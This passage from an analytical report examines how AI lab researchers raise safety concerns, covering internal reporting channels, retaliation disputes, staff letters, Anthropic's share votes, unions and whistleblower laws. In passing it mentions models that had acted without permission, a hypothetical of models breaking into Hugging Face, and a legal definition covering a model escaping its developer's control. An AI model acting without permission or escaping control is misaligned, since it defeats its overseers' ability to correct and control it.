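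Coxon gave up shares that were two months from vesting, but we can't tell from his case how many colleagues stayed to keep theirs. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. If that is right, the public record may be missing researchers whose large grants had only partly vested, but there are too few cases to be confident.

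The table also omits successful objections, as Cumming's list of journal resignations did, so it may make researchers look weaker than they are. It may also err the opposite way, because it includes people with mixed motives, such as Anthropic's founders, who also had personal conflicts, and Sharma, who felt that his work at Anthropic was done.

Worry seems to be far more common than resignation. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building, and Coxon described private fear among executives. Both men were arguing a case and describing other people's feelings. The July letter is firmer evidence because more than 1,300 people signed it themselves, while only a handful resigned in public. But the signatories had also spoken up, so we can't tell from the letter how many others kept quiet.

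A better study would confidentially ask everyone who left a lab's safety teams over several years, whether or not they made news, what they had objected to, how the lab had responded and what they would have lost by going public. It would still miss the people who never left. Reaching them would probably take an anonymous survey that their employer could not trace.

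## Raising concerns without leaving, alone or together

Most researchers who worry about their lab's conduct stay in their jobs. They can still report a concern inside the company, speak publicly under their own name, or act with colleagues.

### Internal reporting channels

Labs have added formal channels for safety complaints since OpenAI's exit terms became news. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 and published a Raising Concerns Policy for staff that October. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised employees a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Complaints about him could go to the board. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to run an anonymous channel.

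A company can have a channel for raising concerns without giving outsiders a way to judge it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

A channel for reporting breaches works much better for a researcher who knows that a team skipped a required test than for one who thinks the required tests are too weak. In the second case, an investigator could truthfully reply that everyone had followed the rules.

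A report's effect also depends on whether the person who receives it can act on it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a chosen deputy decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A complaint that goes up through managers may therefore end with someone who badly wants the release to go ahead.

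OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. It now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A researcher who convinces the committee doesn't need to threaten to resign, because the committee can supply the leverage. OpenAI set up the committee after Jan Leike resigned, but the committee got its explicit authority to halt releases only through the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

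Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little. She also pointed out that many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board and might be swayed by the potential profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

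Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that executives defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee who heard an employee's concern could replace directors but couldn't order more testing.

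Whether staff trust the channels is much harder to document than a written policy. A useful survey would ask them whether they know who reads a report and whether they expect it to change anything. Anonymity is also weaker in a small team. If five people ran an evaluation, a report that quotes its results has only a few likely authors. But using the formal channel leaves a record, which could help an author who is later fired and has to show that managers knew about the complaint.

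### Disputes over retaliation

The best-known early dispute of this kind at an AI company began at Google in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She listed conditions for staying and wrote that if they were not met, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said it had fired her. The company said the paper had ignored relevant research and not gone through review in time.

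More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. The chief executive apologised for the doubts it had raised among staff, but she did not get her job back. Whether she resigned, as Google said, or was fired, as she said, the episode shows that threatening to leave is a weak tactic if the employer would rather lose the person than meet their conditions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its models were badly inadequate, and he sent it to members of the board after a security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning. It later fired him for sharing a different document, about preparing for advanced AI, with three outside researchers.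 According to Aschenbrenner, he had removed anything sensitive, colleagues often shared such documents for feedback, and the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI said that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Nobody disputes that he sent a document to outsiders, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for it. The best evidence would be OpenAI's private records of how it treated other employees who had done the same.

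A case from January 2026 is equally hard to judge. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, but it gives both accounts.

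The timing of the dismissal is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the dismissal was retaliation. Someone responsible for safety raises objections regularly, so a dismissal for any reason is likely to come soon after one. But a company that wanted to punish an objection would probably give another reason.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees who remain at the company draw conclusions from a dismissal even if nobody can prove why it happened. If a colleague had put the chance of losing their own job for objecting at 10% and now puts it at 20%, their expected loss from speaking doubles. This happens even if the company had a good reason for the dismissal, because it usually can't open its personnel files to reassure everyone else. A company that wants to hear objections therefore has a reason to let someone independent review the dismissal of anyone who recently made one.

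### Why acting together changes the calculation

The researcher in the earlier example, with a poor fallback job and a 30% chance of dismissal, expected to lose $900,000 by objecting alone. Suppose instead that 100 people sign the same objection, and that the lab would fire at most five of them, chosen at random. Each signer's chance of dismissal is then at most 5%, so the expected loss is at most $150,000. With 1,000 signers, that maximum falls to $15,000.

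Acting together also changes the lab's calculation. If losing a researcher would cost the lab $5 million and a month's delay would cost $20 million, one researcher with a 40% chance of leaving could not win the delay, because the expected cost of refusing would be only $2 million. If 100 researchers signed the request and each had a 10% chance of leaving, the lab would expect to lose ten people and $50 million by refusing. That probably understates the cost, since the people who could train the replacements might leave too.

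But a lab could choose to fire the organisers, or the people whose work it could most easily do without. The first few signers also take a large risk before others join them. Organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. They can also let people sign anonymously, but then the lab can't tell whether the signers are people it would struggle to replace.

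Google's responses to two employee protests suggest that both the number of protesters and their methods matter. It dropped Project Maven in 2018 after about 3,000 employees signed a letter. In April 2024 a much smaller group held sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with Israel's government, and Google fired 28 employees and then about 20 more. Google said all of them had disrupted work, while the organisers said some had only been watching. Signing a letter doesn't give a company the same grounds for dismissal as occupying its offices.

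### Three letters from AI staff

Three letters at frontier labs show how differently collective action can work.

| | OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | More than 700 of about 770 staff | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1,134 at launch, later more than 1,300, from several labs |
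| Demand | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Let staff criticise their employer and report risks without retaliation | Help develop ways to slow automated AI development |
| Who had to act | OpenAI's board | AI companies | The US government |
| Signers' exposure | Low once most staff had signed | High for serving OpenAI staff, all of whom signed anonymously | Very low, since chief scientists and a chief executive signed |
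| Result | Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left | Some later policies met parts of the demand | No known change in a lab's plans because of the letter |

#### Restoring Sam Altman

The 2023 OpenAI letter is the clearest evidence that AI staff can overturn a decision by their company's leadership. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and the board could meet their demand in an afternoon without delaying the company's work or reducing its revenue. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

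Once several hundred people had signed, the fear of retaliation had largely shifted from signing to refusing. The board could not fire most of the company, while anyone who refused might soon be working for a chief executive they had declined to support. So the more than 700 people who signed did not necessarily all feel equally strongly.

Stokel-Walker describes huge pressure from investors alongside the employee revolt. Microsoft, which made the employees' threat credible, was also OpenAI's largest investor. The letter might have achieved less if Microsoft had sided with the board.

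An independent review later found that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so employees had not overruled a safety decision. But they had defeated the body responsible for overruling the chief executive if necessary, and future directors will remember that. The board had explained very little, however, and many employees may have thought it was destroying the company for no good reason.

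Staff who wanted to delay a model would probably not get an offer like Microsoft's, because no large company has an obvious reason to hire another company's whole workforce to support a delay.

#### Thirteen signatures in June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

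They asked companies for four commitments. Companies would stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They would also not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other routes had failed. The last commitment was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

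Of the seven people who signed by name, five had already left OpenAI and one had left DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind. The four signatories still working at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. This is a tiny sample, but it is consistent with current staff fearing consequences even after OpenAI had promised not to touch their vested equity.

Thirteen people, eight of whom had already left, could hardly threaten to stop a lab from working, so they relied on publicity and the support of well-known scientists, including Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy four months later, and Anthropic's 2026 promise about non-disparagement terms covers much of the letter's first demand. The letter probably helped, but the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers had already pushed both companies toward such changes. The letter may have had more effect on lawmakers, some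 of whom have since proposed to protect AI employees who report dangers that are not illegal.

#### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had about a hundred times as many signers. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

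*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a statement whose signatories wanted to make slowing down possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

An employee at either company therefore took almost no risk by signing, and might even have pleased a manager. The statement is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is widespread and reaches the top of the labs. Because it contained no requests to the employers, it is weak evidence that staff have power over them. It even gave the employers a reason not to act alone, by describing each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself.

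One signer, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. This was a personal comment that the other signers had not agreed to.

The statement had little visible effect on what the labs did next. Nolan links the growing concern behind it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's steps to pause training that summer, but both companies were also investigating models that had acted without permission, which was reason enough to pause. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that the company would accept outside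 evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would pace development only if the whole industry did.

The statement could still make later demands easier. Schulman said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A researcher who suspected they were the only worried person on their team can now check whether colleagues signed, and may find that their manager did. In the model of health-service whistleblowing described earlier, people speak up only if they expect enough support, so it helps to know who shares a concern.

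A letter signed at several labs could also give researchers unusual leverage. A lab that loses staff would normally try to recruit from its rivals, but it can't easily do that if the rivals' researchers are making the same demand. Because there are only a few frontier labs, organisers can also reach a large share of the relevant people. *Pacing the Frontier* showed that organisers could collect the signatures, but it did not test whether people would still sign if the letter threatened a walkout.

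### Serving staff who backed Coxon

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two senior colleagues supported parts of his warning while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Nolan reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one.

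Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had methods that could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

Most companies would not welcome such posts from a team leader a few weeks before a stock-market listing, because an investor could reasonably take a statement that the company has no plan for its central safety problem as bad news. The two men posted under their own names, which supports the view that some senior safety researchers can criticise their employer in public without leaving.

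But the risk may have been smaller than it looks from outside. Many AI researchers hold similar views. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, with consequences as bad as extinction. Amodei said days later that he largely agreed with Coxon. Hubinger and Marks were also describing a danger and a shortage of solutions, not asking Anthropic to cancel a release. An unknown junior researcher who publicly called a specific product unsafe would test Anthropic's tolerance much more.

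Their support may have mattered most to Coxon. Critics could dismiss someone who had spent only a few months at the company more easily than they could dismiss the person in charge of its alignment science. Colleagues who stay can confirm what a departing researcher says, and they still have access to the evidence.

### Employee votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has also given all employees except the co-founders a formal vote, through Class E shares created in its prospectus, but only on what it calls "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, which suggests that employees can block certain changes to how the company is governed but have no say in how it is run.

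The most important of them seems to concern the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A few weeks earlier, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders do so, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent.

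How much the employees' vote adds depends on who holds the rest of the power. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single share, so they can choose all three. Class E shares carry no votes in ordinary elections.

If Mowshowitz is right, employees gain leverage when the founders and the trust disagree. Suppose the trust elected directors who wanted to hold back a model, and the founders wanted to remove that obstacle. The founders would need the employees' support, and employees could protect the trust by refusing it, without having to resign.

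But employees could also help the founders win. OpenAI's staff did much the same in 2023, when they sided with their chief executive against the board. Class E shares would give Anthropic's staff an orderly way to do this, and trustees who knew that might hesitate to challenge a popular founder. The vote could therefore make Anthropic more or less cautious, depending on what most employees want.

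Safety researchers would be a small part of that majority. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had one vote, even 400 safety researchers would have less than 8% of the votes, and 400 is ten times the number in the 2025 count of the field. Most other employees would also own shares that might fall in value if the trust slowed the company down.

Employees who own ordinary Class A shares can vote those too, but their votes usually won't change the outcome. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share. Its votes are then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and it would pass. Staff with large holdings could help decide such a vote, although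 millions of publicly traded shares would count too.

None of these rights lets employees delay a particular model. Employees can't use their Class E votes to call for another test, and the rights don't help a safety researcher who has lost an argument with a manager.

### Unions

A union, unlike a letter, could offer a lasting organisation with money, lawyers and a membership list. This might help because, in Gehlbach's model, people who have already organised can bargain over the next dispute with less effort.

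The Alphabet Workers Union started in January 2021 with a few hundred members at Google and its sister companies. It accepts contractors as well as direct employees. Google does not bargain with it over a company-wide contract, so the union has relied mainly on campaigns and on disputes involving particular groups of workers.

Some of Google DeepMind's London staff have moved closer to unionising. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its work with military organisations, and that August some of them told *TIME* they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Within months the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to the dropped promise and to Google's sale of technology to Israel's military.

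This sequence fits Hirschman's account of voice: people tried to organise after their polite requests failed. Some did leave, but DeepMind's British staff also faced non-compete clauses that made leaving harder than in California, which may have encouraged others to stay and press for change. They organised over who would use the technology, and a large group can more easily oppose a contract with an army than a technical judgement about whether a model needs more testing, which most employees cannot check.

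Even a recognised union might have little formal say over model releases. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires them to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A union could still represent a researcher facing discipline after an objection, pay for a lawyer, or negotiate protection from dismissal. Each of these would make it less risky for researchers to speak up.

High pay makes unions harder to start. In Gehlbach's model, people with good alternatives gain less by organising, and a researcher with three job offers may not see why they need a union. They also may not want to bargain jointly with colleagues who care mainly about pay.

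A strike would pressure a lab only if it stopped work the lab needed. A training run might stop within days if the engineers who keep it going walked out. A walkout by the people who test models for dangerous behaviour would delay a release only if the lab refused to release a model without their results. Otherwise, the lab would release the model on schedule without the tests.

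## Legal protections and changes to employment contracts

A researcher who raises a concern may lose their job or shares, break a contract, or struggle to find comparable work. Most laws and contract changes deal with only one or two of these risks.

| Risk | What could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Bans on retaliation, reinstatement, back pay | Dismissals the employer can justify on other grounds |
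| Loss of shares | Bans on cancelling vested shares, equal access to share sales, damages that include shares | Unvested shares after a voluntary resignation |
| Contractual silence | Bans on clauses that prevent or discourage reports | Most limits on what staff can tell the public |
| A poor next job | Limits on non-competes, independent research jobs, income funds | Loss of access to unreleased models |

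### Dangers that break no law

*A Right to Warn* complains that ordinary whistleblower laws rarely cover lawful conduct. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, though they name New York as an exception. It is unclear whether the law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had foreseen that the company's models might break into Hugging Face and had warned a government body.

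Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. They can also require labs to take certain precautions, so that a researcher who reports a lab for neglecting them is reporting a violation of the law.

A stock-market listing also gives researchers a little more protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the Act might protect a researcher there who reported a belief that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but it would not protect one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

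### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses both approaches. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026.

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, probably would not have. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law.

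An eligible employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model behaving in certain ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who expected a model to cause 20 deaths in separate incidents would not meet this test.

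Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which may be more useful. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A researcher who knows that a team skipped a test the framework requires can therefore report a violation without showing that anyone might die. However, the lab writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

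SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues who can investigate, but not disclosures to journalists or the public.

An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether letting the retaliation stand would frighten other employees. Such an order could make a dismissal much less damaging, because a researcher who gets their job back within weeks loses little pay and few shares.

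The law does less to make a lab act on a report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules, up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the lab $20 million, so the penalty would be cheaper than waiting. Bad publicity could add to the cost of the penalty, but the law keeps employees' reports out of public records.

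From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. This should give outsiders their first official evidence of how often researchers use the law.

### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has many of the same safety rules as SB 53 but no whistleblower section. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Members of the public will be able to report serious incidents to a state office, and an employee could too. But the act doesn't protect employees who report or let them sue, so they would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

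European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so poor testing can itself be illegal. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain European laws, and the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for extending that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

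The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the company or a public authority, but need reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. They can also go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. The employer has to show that any action it took against them was not retaliation, and contracts can't waive their rights. National law determines how much compensation they can get.

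The European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting channel. But many frontier researchers work in California or London, where the EU's whistleblower directive is unlikely to help someone get a job back. The directive should be more useful to staff at Mistral AI and in American labs' EU offices. Britain's whistleblower law protects some reports that a person's health or safety is in danger, which could help researchers at Google DeepMind in London.

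### The proposed federal law

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. The House version (H.R. 3460) has the same wording on retaliation, according to Congress.wiki.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem.

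Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's test is whether the person "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies. A reasonable mistake would therefore meet the test, but a sincere fear with no basis would not.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows the limits of the protection the bill would provide. His memo to board members about model theft seems close to what the bill covers, but sharing a different document with three outside researchers does not. Even if the bill had been in force, a court would have had to decide which of the two led to his dismissal.

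Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

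In the earlier example, a researcher with a poor fallback had a 30% chance of losing $3 million by objecting, for an expected loss of $900,000. If the bill gave them a 40% chance of recovering that $3 million, the expected loss would fall to $540,000. It would fall further if the prospect of a lawsuit made the lab less likely to fire them.

There is no public sign that Congress had passed the bill by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed the Senate version as in committee that summer. In June the bill's sponsors also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of a vote. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress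 begins in January 2027.

Other federal proposals could give researchers a more powerful body to report concerns to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, which Hashim et al. say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

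### Gaps in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, published a critique in July 2026. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but want several changes, including one to how it treats shares.

The bill provides for double back pay, but it is unclear whether that includes equity. Suppose the researcher with the $6 million grant earns a salary of $500,000 a year, is fired after 18 months, and waits two years for a ruling. By then they have lost $1 million in salary and $3 million in shares that would have vested. Double back pay would be $2 million, half their loss, if it covered only salary, and $8 million if it also covered the shares.

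Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let people recover vested shares. They are less sure about unvested shares, because courts often treat their value as speculative, and one court recently ruled that stock options are not wages. They propose adding equity to the definition of back pay.

They warn against a remedy that covers only 20 to 30% of the harm. But the figures they cite suggest a smaller shortfall for a typical engineer. Self-reported data put median engineering pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% in equity. Double back pay on the non-equity portion would equal 86 to 112% of total pay. The shortfall would be much larger for people whose shares have risen sharply since the grant.

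Another gap affects the many researchers at American labs who need an employer to sponsor their visas, since dismissal could force them to leave the country. Under the critique's proposal, withdrawing sponsorship would count as retaliation, and researchers could keep working while their complaints are pending. This would help some of the researchers with the weakest outside options, because even an eager new employer has to arrange sponsorship before they can stay.

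The bill also leaves out many independent testers. A METR employee who finds that a lab has misreported test results works for METR, not the lab, and the lab may not pay METR at all. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar problem. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later changed the law. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a lab has given access under a written agreement.

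They would also remove the words about failing to respond "appropriately" to a danger. Under that wording, a researcher might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate. The lab could point to a brief investigation and argue that the researcher had no protection.

Another proposal would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise. This would help people like the OpenAI executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch. But a safety researcher who made a protected report every two months would always be within the 90 days, so the employer would have to justify any dismissal. That burden may be worth accepting in order to hear about serious dangers, but it would make it harder for a company to dismiss an employee who is bad at their job.

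### Secrets, security and unfounded claims

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that companies could face complaints about subjective concerns, such as allegedly biased algorithms or inadequate safeguards. The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover many companies that only use it. An insurer could therefore face a claim from an employee who disliked its claims-processing software. The reasonable-belief requirement should exclude the weakest complaints, but the insurer might still have to pay lawyers to show that a belief was unreasonable.

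Trade secrets are easier to protect when reports go to a small number of officials. Under SB 53, California officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government. A regulator could still leak a report, but labs already give officials confidential information about their models.

Public disclosure is harder to defend. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when official channels had failed, when there was an imminent and serious danger, or when the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile. They would not protect disclosures of classified information, but much of what labs keep secret isn't classified. A researcher who reveals a security flaw to warn the public might also help attackers use it. A better rule might protect someone who says publicly that a serious flaw exists but gives the technical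 details only to officials.

### Clauses that discourage reporting

According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that employees often stay silent because they don't know their agreements are unenforceable. The federal bill would help these employees defend themselves after they speak up, but it would not punish a company for using an unenforceable clause.

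The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a stronger rule. Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding reports to the SEC. A contract can violate the rule even if the company never enforces it and no one stays silent because of it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

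Whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI in 2024. Luskin reports that they wrote to the SEC's chairman alleging that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations and required employees to get permission before contacting federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made workers give up any whistleblower rewards. The company said it had since corrected the agreements. Luskin, writing the following year, called the agreements "allegedly illegal" and mentioned no penalty.

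Gitau and colleagues want Congress to write a similar rule for AI. SB 53 already bars labs from making contracts that prevent protected reports and requires them to tell eligible employees about their rights. But a vague clause might discourage a report without preventing it.

State laws on silencing clauses, such as those Sockin and colleagues studied, mostly protect people who talk about unlawful conduct at work. Neither those laws nor the federal bill would clearly have stopped OpenAI from asking Daniel Kokotajlo not to criticise lawful decisions in public. SB 53 wouldn't have either, because it protects only reports made to certain people.

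Labs could fill this gap through employment contracts without waiting for Congress. They could limit secrecy clauses to real secrets, promise never to cancel vested shares, and show candidates their exit agreements before they accept a job. Researchers with several offers could insist on these terms, since competition for staff has already led OpenAI to drop its vesting cliff.

New York's Trapped at Work Act restricts agreements that make employees repay money if they leave early. But Mondaq's *New York State and City Legislative Update* notes that the law appears to allow repayment of sign-on and retention bonuses and doesn't mention the forfeiture of restricted stock. It will therefore do little for a researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares. Fines range from $1,000 to $5,000. Goldberg Segalla's *New York State Amends “Trapped at Work Act”* says it is unclear whether the amended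 law takes effect on 19 December 2026.

### Improving researchers' alternatives

Researchers who can easily find other work have less need for a court to reinstate them. A ban on non-competes would help most in Britain, since California already refuses to enforce them, but it would have to cover highly paid staff.

More money for independent research would help less if organisations such as METR are short of people rather than funds. Access to models may matter more.

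One of the three federal bills, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. Researchers could then study unreleased models without working for a lab or depending on its goodwill. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This requirement should also create jobs, but auditors have a reason to avoid annoying a developer that can replace them.

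Legal aid can help even well-paid researchers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants, helps people find lawyers, and arranges anonymous consultations with technical experts. In the earlier example of a former employee who feared a lawsuit, each act of criticism had an expected cost of $20,000, half of it from legal defence. Free legal help would cut the total to $10,000.

An income fund does less for someone who would otherwise earn millions. If it raised a researcher's fallback from $1 million to $1.5 million, their expected loss from objecting would fall from $900,000 to $750,000. The same $500,000 could make a much bigger difference to a junior researcher with no savings.

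A binding promise not to cancel vested shares would probably help sought-after researchers most, since they can already get good jobs elsewhere. The promise should also give former staff the same right to sell their shares as current staff.

### Losses that remain

None of these laws entitles someone to compensation for unvested shares they forfeit by resigning voluntarily. The employer hasn't retaliated, and the employee hasn't yet earned the shares. Jacob Coxon would have lost his Anthropic shares under any of them.

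A contract could let shares vest early when a researcher resigns over safety, but this would give anyone leaving for a better job a reason to claim a safety concern. An independent panel could check the claims, though it would have to judge both the danger and the researcher's motives. Monthly vesting without a cliff is simpler, but it protects only the shares a researcher has already earned.

The law also can't replace everything that comes with a job at a frontier lab. The federal bill would stop an employer from blacklisting a former researcher, but it would not make a rival hire them. A researcher whose warning lowered the company's share price would still lose money on the shares they kept. Someone who won reinstatement would get back their job and pay, but colleagues might stop inviting them to the meetings where they had learned about the danger.
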